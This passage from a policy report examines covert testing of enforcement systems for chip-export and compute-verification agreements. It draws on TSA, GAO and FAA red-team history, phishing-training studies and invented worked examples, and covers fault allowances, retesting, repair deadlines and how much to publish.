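Cankaya proposes that the two governments agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, until investigators can tell whether a mismatch was caused by error or malice. He doesn't specify the steps, since choosing them is partly a political question. Planted cases could show whether a proposed series works. The control team would stage three kinds of mismatch at a neutral site: a hardware fault, such as one altered bit in a stored answer; a software error, such as a setting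 that an update recorded wrongly; and a fraud, in which the declared model isn't the one that ran. Some of the frauds should come with a plausible excuse, and the investigators wouldn't be told which kind of mismatch they were examining.

The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Staged cause | Called fraud | Called hardware fault | Called software error | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
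| Fraud (40) | 26 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Hardware fault (40) | 2 | 33 | 3 | 2 |
| Software error (20) | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1 |

The investigators recognised 65% of the frauds and wrongly accused the operator in 5 of the 60 innocent cases, or 8%. Innocent cases will be far more common in practice. Suppose that in a year 120 checks fail for innocent reasons and 2 because of fraud. On average, the investigators would make 10 false accusations and 1.3 correct ones, so only about one accusation in nine would be right.

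Adding steps makes accusations much more reliable. If inspectors examine the machine itself, and this clears 90% of the wrongly accused while confirming 90% of the frauds, 54% of the remaining accusations are right. Another step of the same quality raises this to 91%. Together, the two steps reduce the expected number of frauds caught only from 1.3 to 1.05. These figures assume that the steps make independent mistakes. If all of them rely on the same faulty log, the later ones add little, and running planted cases through the whole series would reveal this.

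### An allowance for faults

The two governments also need to agree on how many faults are normal. Suppose auditors check 3,000 records a month, as in the earlier example of 100,000 chips, and 10 checks fail for innocent reasons. With no allowance, the countries would have ten disputes a month. If they allow 18 failures a month before requiring an explanation, an honest country would exceed the limit by chance about once in 12 years.

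The allowance also limits how much cheating a country can blame on faults. Because auditors check one record in a thousand, ten additional failures a month correspond to about 10,000 false records, or ten of the earlier reference jobs. A country cheating on this scale would have a 62% chance of exceeding the allowance in the first month and a 94% chance within three months. If it falsified only two jobs a month, it would have a 63% chance of staying within the allowance for a year. But those 24 jobs would total less than 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations, an amount the other side could probably tolerate.

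Failures of the monitoring country's equipment need a limit too. Cankaya notes that the country could make its equipment fail on purpose to send a secret signal home, at one bit per failure. At 18 failures a month, stealing a 256-bit encryption key this way would take more than 14 months.

The monitored government will argue for a high allowance for equipment failures, and the monitoring government for a low one. They can settle the argument by having the same equipment run honestly at a neutral site for several months and counting the failures. Any faults that the control team later stages at monitored sites should be subtracted from the country's failure count, or the test could push an honest country over its limit.

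The organisers could also use a neutral site to measure national bias. They could prepare pairs of equally difficult cases and tell investigators that one came from their own country and the other from the rival. If investigators called fraud in 10% of the cases attributed to their own country and 40% of those attributed to the rival, about 29 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large gap would be a good reason to hide each case's country of origin from investigators.

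## Reporting results, repairing faults and testing again

A government that discovers a gap in its monitoring is no safer until someone closes it. The people who run covert tests usually can't rewrite a procedure or buy a new scanner, so they pass their findings to an office that can. That office may be slow, short of money or embarrassed by the result.

### Nine faults and no repairs

In 2015 the TSA set up a single process for repairing serious weaknesses, because its earlier arrangements left nobody clearly accountable. Its Inspection office could submit a fault it had found in covert tests, and a committee would name an "owner", the office that had to lead the repair. By September 2018 Inspection had submitted nine faults, three of which directly concerned the screening of passengers and bags. GAO found that the process had resolved none of them. The TSA had closed one after two years,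 but only because the office concerned had changed its policy in response to Inspection's early findings.

The other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years. Three had gone without an owner for four, five and seven months before being assigned one in September 2018, during GAO's audit. TSA officials said that technical repairs involve many offices, and that changes of leadership or staff had delayed two of the faults for over two years. The process also had no deadlines, and nobody was responsible for flagging when an office fell behind.

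GAO made nine recommendations about the TSA's covert tests and has since closed all nine as implemented. Under the TSA's revised rules, GAO reports, the committee has 60 days to name an owner for each fault and make a plan. Each fault also gets a senior sponsor and a quarterly review, and missed deadlines are reported to the agency's top leadership. "Implemented" means that the TSA adopted these rules, not that it repaired the faults. In June 2019, after the first revision, GAO found that the process had still not closed any of the original nine faults, and GAO doesn't report what became of them in its later entries on the recommendations.

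Slow repair is common across the department. In May 2025, GAO had 39 priority recommendations open for Homeland Security, on many subjects besides covert tests. In its next letter, GAO reported that the department had implemented five of them. Two others were no longer valid and GAO had added seven, so the total was 39 again.

### The finding that TSA leaders were not cleared to see

The department can move quickly when its head wants it to. In 2015, when auditors reportedly got mock weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, the secretary summoned the TSA's leaders within 24 hours of the preliminary results and ordered an immediate repair plan, according to Roth (2015), the inspector general at the time. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the agency's internal tests had already produced similar results. The response was probably different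 this time because outsiders had found the problem and told someone who could demand a repair. Roth hoped that the TSA would stop "sweeping its problems under the rug".

Ten years later, a similar audit went very differently. On 8 July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security secretary, let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. Undercover testers working for the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, reportedly found that some body scanners couldn't screen shoes properly. On 26 August Cuffari sent Noem a "Seven-Day Letter", a rarely used warning that a secretary must forward to Congress within a week.

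The department classified the key finding Top Secret, and on 18 September Noem limited access to it to 13 people: three members of Congress, two of the inspector general's staff, seven department employees and one person in the president's executive office. No TSA leader was on the list, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on internal letters. Cuffari asked the department to lift the restriction so that his auditors could discuss the problem with TSA, which had to fix it, but he got no answer.

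He issued the final report on 1 November 2025. The department had 90 days, until 30 January 2026, to say whether it agreed and what it would do. It missed the deadline and did not reply to letters Cuffari sent in December, February and March. Noem had meanwhile testified under oath that "all of the recommendations" had been implemented. On 4 March Cuffari wrote to the TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, that he had received no evidence of this, "written or oral".

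The department disputes the criticism. Its spokespeople said that it had taken all the recommended steps, and cited more than 1,000 covert tests as evidence that the shoe policy was safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. But the number of tests doesn't show the detection rate, and if none of the tests involved shoes, they provide no evidence about this fault.

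It is also unclear how much the TSA's leaders knew. In a letter of 3 April, published in her office's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, Democratic senator Tammy Duckworth says McNeill testified that she had read the final report in November and agreed with it. This fits the other accounts if McNeill's copy left out the restricted finding. If her copy included it, secrecy can't explain why the TSA failed to reply.

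Noem left office in March 2026, but the shoe policy was still in force in early April, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). The Senate confirmed a new TSA administrator, David Cummins, on 7 August. *Airport Alert* (2026), from the airport executives' association AAAE, lists morale, private screeners and modernisation among his priorities. There seems to be no public record of a reply to the audit.

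A chip regulator can prevent this kind of blockage by deciding before the first test who will receive the results. The list should always include the office that would have to make the repair and one body outside the agency, and no single official should be able to remove either.

### The red team before September 2001

Before the TSA existed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversaw airport security and had its own red team. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one of the team's leaders, Bogdan Dzakovic, told the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, that the team had got through security in up to 90% of its tests and that managers had not acted on its reports. In 2003 the office announced that an official investigation had confirmed that the red team was grossly mismanaged and that this had endangered the public.

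CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* quotes a former FAA agent as saying that the attacks should never have happened, because the government knew of the weaknesses. That may be too strong, since FAA rules then allowed knives with blades under four inches, and even perfect screeners might have let some of the hijackers' weapons through. But because the reports were ignored, the agency kept relying on checkpoints that its own testers could usually beat.

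### Finding the cause of a miss

A repair has to address the reason for the miss. When a screener failed a test, TSA testers recorded one of three causes.

- **Knowledge:** the screener didn't know what the procedure required.
- **Skill:** the screener knew the procedure but carried it out wrongly.
- **Value:** the screener didn't treat the procedure as important enough.

In fiscal year 2017 testers chose one of these causes more often than the other two. Headquarters testers chose it for most of the failures GAO observed, and said they picked it by default once they had ruled out the others. The TSA keeps the name of the cause secret. Value is a plausible guess, because a tester can check knowledge with a question and skill with a demonstration, but can't easily see how important someone thought a step was.

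In 2017, a study by the department's science office had already found that testers were unsure what the categories meant. The TSA began writing better guidance but stopped in 2018 because it was moving its tests to another office. It issued clearer definitions in May 2020 and later that year introduced a system in which testers choose from a list of causes tied to the procedure being tested.

A bigger problem is that all three categories describe the screener. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), which an official from the inspector general's office gave to Congress, also attributes failures to vague procedures and the limits of technology. If a scanner can't detect items inside shoes, a tester who must choose among knowledge, skill and value will record the wrong cause, and the TSA may then retrain a screener who did nothing wrong.

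One of the TSA's more successful repairs was to change the X-ray operators' task rather than the operators. In early 2016 it combined test results from several offices and found that operators kept misjudging certain kinds of object, partly because the images took too much time and effort to interpret. It tried having passengers put electronics larger than a phone in a separate bin, which gave operators a clearer image. Detection improved in the trial, and by September 2018 the procedure was in use nationwide.

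A chip regulator can check whether the analyst is the cause by giving the same alert to ten of the analyst's colleagues. If eight of them also dismiss it, the fault probably lies in the software, the instructions or the workload. If only one does, training the analyst may help.

### Whether retraining works

The best evidence on retraining comes from mock phishing, in which an employer sends its staff fake versions of the emails that criminals use to steal passwords. Anyone who clicks the link usually sees a short lesson. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested such lessons on about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The researchers randomly assigned staff to one of several kinds of lesson or to a control group that got no lesson after clicking, and sent ten mock phishing campaigns over eight months.

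Trained staff failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. Staff who had recently completed the hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. One reason is that few people studied the lessons. About three-quarters of visits to the training page lasted a minute or less.

The wording of the email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update a password, compared with 31% for a supposed change to the holiday policy. An employer that sent the holiday email one year and the password email the next could report a large improvement even if its employees had learned nothing.

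Other studies have found both benefit and harm. *School of Phish* (Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2009) reports a much smaller trial, with 515 students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University. People trained in much the same way fell for fewer mock emails, and the benefit lasted at least 28 days. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the lessons made people more likely to fall for later emails. In the San Diego study, people who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

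Short automatic lessons seem to do little, but this doesn't settle whether more intensive retraining works. Headquarters testers at the TSA discussed each test in person with the screeners and their supervisors, which is a much stronger treatment than a web page. An agency that relies on such retraining should still test it by retraining a random half of those who fail and comparing them with the rest. Lain and colleagues also found a repair that didn't require every employee to be careful. Employees could report suspicious emails with a button, and a few quick reports were enough to reveal a new attack on the whole company.

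### Deadlines and the second test

A bill before Congress, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4126* (2025), would give the TSA fixed deadlines. Representative Crane introduced it on 25 June 2025, and it went to the House Committee on Homeland Security. It doesn't appear to have become law, and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes. The middle column below lists its deadlines. The last column lists shorter suggested deadlines for a chip regulator, because smugglers can move thousands of chips in the time the bill allows for a decision.

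| Step | H.R. 4126 | Chip regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Name an owner | No deadline | 7 days |
| Put temporary protection in place | Not required | 14 days |
| Find the cause | 90 days after identifying the fault | 30 days |
| Decide whether to repair it | 150 days after the analysis | 30 days after the analysis |
| Finish the repair | By a date the TSA sets | By a date approved outside the agency |
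| Test again | Within 180 days of the repair | Within 60 days, before closing the fault |

The bill would require the TSA to justify in writing any decision to leave a fault unrepaired. But it sets no limit on how long a repair can take. If one took six months, the whole sequence could last about 20 months. The bill also requires a second test only "to the extent applicable", which gives the TSA some room to skip it.

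The second test should come before anyone declares the fault repaired, because a plan or a training record doesn't show that the repair worked. Under the TSA's process in 2018, a committee could close a fault if it judged the remaining risk acceptable, and Inspection might or might not test again afterwards.

A better result on a retest can be due to luck. Suppose a check always misses 20% of violations, and the regulator investigates whenever the check misses three or more out of ten. The check misses 3.5 on average in the rounds that trigger an investigation, and 2 on average in the next round, even if nobody has repaired anything. A regulator that retests only its worst performers will therefore usually see improvement, and will tend to credit whatever it did between the tests.

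A few tests are enough to show that a check isn't passing by luck despite a severe fault. If a check misses 80% of violations, its chance of catching five out of five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If it misses 20%, that chance is 33%, so five catches are only weak evidence against a fault of that size.

The second round should include the original scenario and variations on it. If the original test moved a chip to Tokyo, a hasty engineer could pass the repeat by adding a rule about Tokyo. Moving chips to Seoul and Jakarta as well would show whether the repair is general.

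### How much to publish

Reporting rules affect cheats as well as the agency. In the simplest model, a cheat weighs the gain from a violation against the expected penalty, and is deterred if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, the chance of being caught has to be above 20% to deter cheating. (If a cheat who is caught also loses the gain, a chance above 17% is enough.) In the first section's illustration, enforcement caught 18% of displaced chips. The expected penalty is then 0.18 × 50, or 9, which is less than the gain, so cheating is still worthwhile. The regulator could restore deterrence by catching more cheats or by raising the penalty above 56.

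Deterrence depends on how likely cheats think they are to be caught, which may be far from the true chance. If the true chance is 18%, publishing it encourages some cheats who thought it was 30% and deters some who thought it was 10%. Hiding a low figure may therefore prevent some cheating for a while, but it also removes the pressure to repair faults in enforcement.

An invented example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose 100 firms a year have a chance to cheat, the gains from cheating are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and the penalty is 50. The firms believe the chance of being caught is 30%, but the true chance is 18%. A repair would raise the true chance to 50%, and publishing that figure would deter all of them.

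- If the regulator hides the result and takes three years to make the repair, 25 firms cheat each year and enforcement misses about 62 violations in total.
- If it publishes the result at once and this gets the repair done in a year, 55 firms cheat and enforcement misses about 45.
- If it keeps the result secret for a year, makes the repair in that time and then publishes both, 25 firms cheat and enforcement misses about 21.

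Publishing immediately is better than three years of secrecy only if it leads to a repair within about 16 months. Delayed release does best here, but only because the regulator makes the repair within the year.

| What the regulator releases | What cheats learn | Pressure to repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed briefings for legislators | Nothing, unless someone leaks | Depends on the few people present | They can't complain publicly about what they heard |
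| Yearly totals | The average chance of being caught | Moderate | The mix of tests can change the average |
| Full results after a fixed delay | Mostly faults already repaired | Strong, if nobody can move the date | Some repairs take longer than the delay |
| Full results at once | Which breaches work now | Strongest | Invites cheats to use them |

Closed briefings sometimes get results. International Airport Review reported that after one in 2017, the TSA publicly accepted the findings and promised to act on them, while the committee's chair reminded members that everything they had heard "must remain classified". But the 2025 audit showed the weakness of relying on briefings, because Cuffari couldn't discuss its substance with anyone in Congress outside the approved group.

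H.R. 4126 would require yearly totals for the largest airports, including the number of tests and the overall pass and failure rates. It would exclude results for individual airports and details of the scenarios. An overall pass rate is easy to distort, even unintentionally, because it rises whenever easier items make up more of the tests. The agency should keep some of the tests the same every year and report the trend for those.

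Publishing the detection rate has to be compulsory. If a regulator publishes the rate only when it is good, cheats can infer from a missing figure that the rate is low.

For chips, a combination seems best. The regulator would immediately brief the repairing office and an outside body, publish totals every year, and release the full results after the second test or after 18 months, whichever came first. It could leave the results with the custodian of the sealed test register, who would release them when they were due even if the regulator objected. If a dangerous fault was still unrepaired by then, the outside body could allow a delay, but it would have to announce that one repair was overdue.

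GAO's 2019 audit is an encouraging precedent for announcing overdue repairs. GAO published the number of open faults and how long each had been open, but did not describe the faults or give any detection rates. Cheats learned little they could use, and by June, two months later, the TSA had set deadlines for its repair process.
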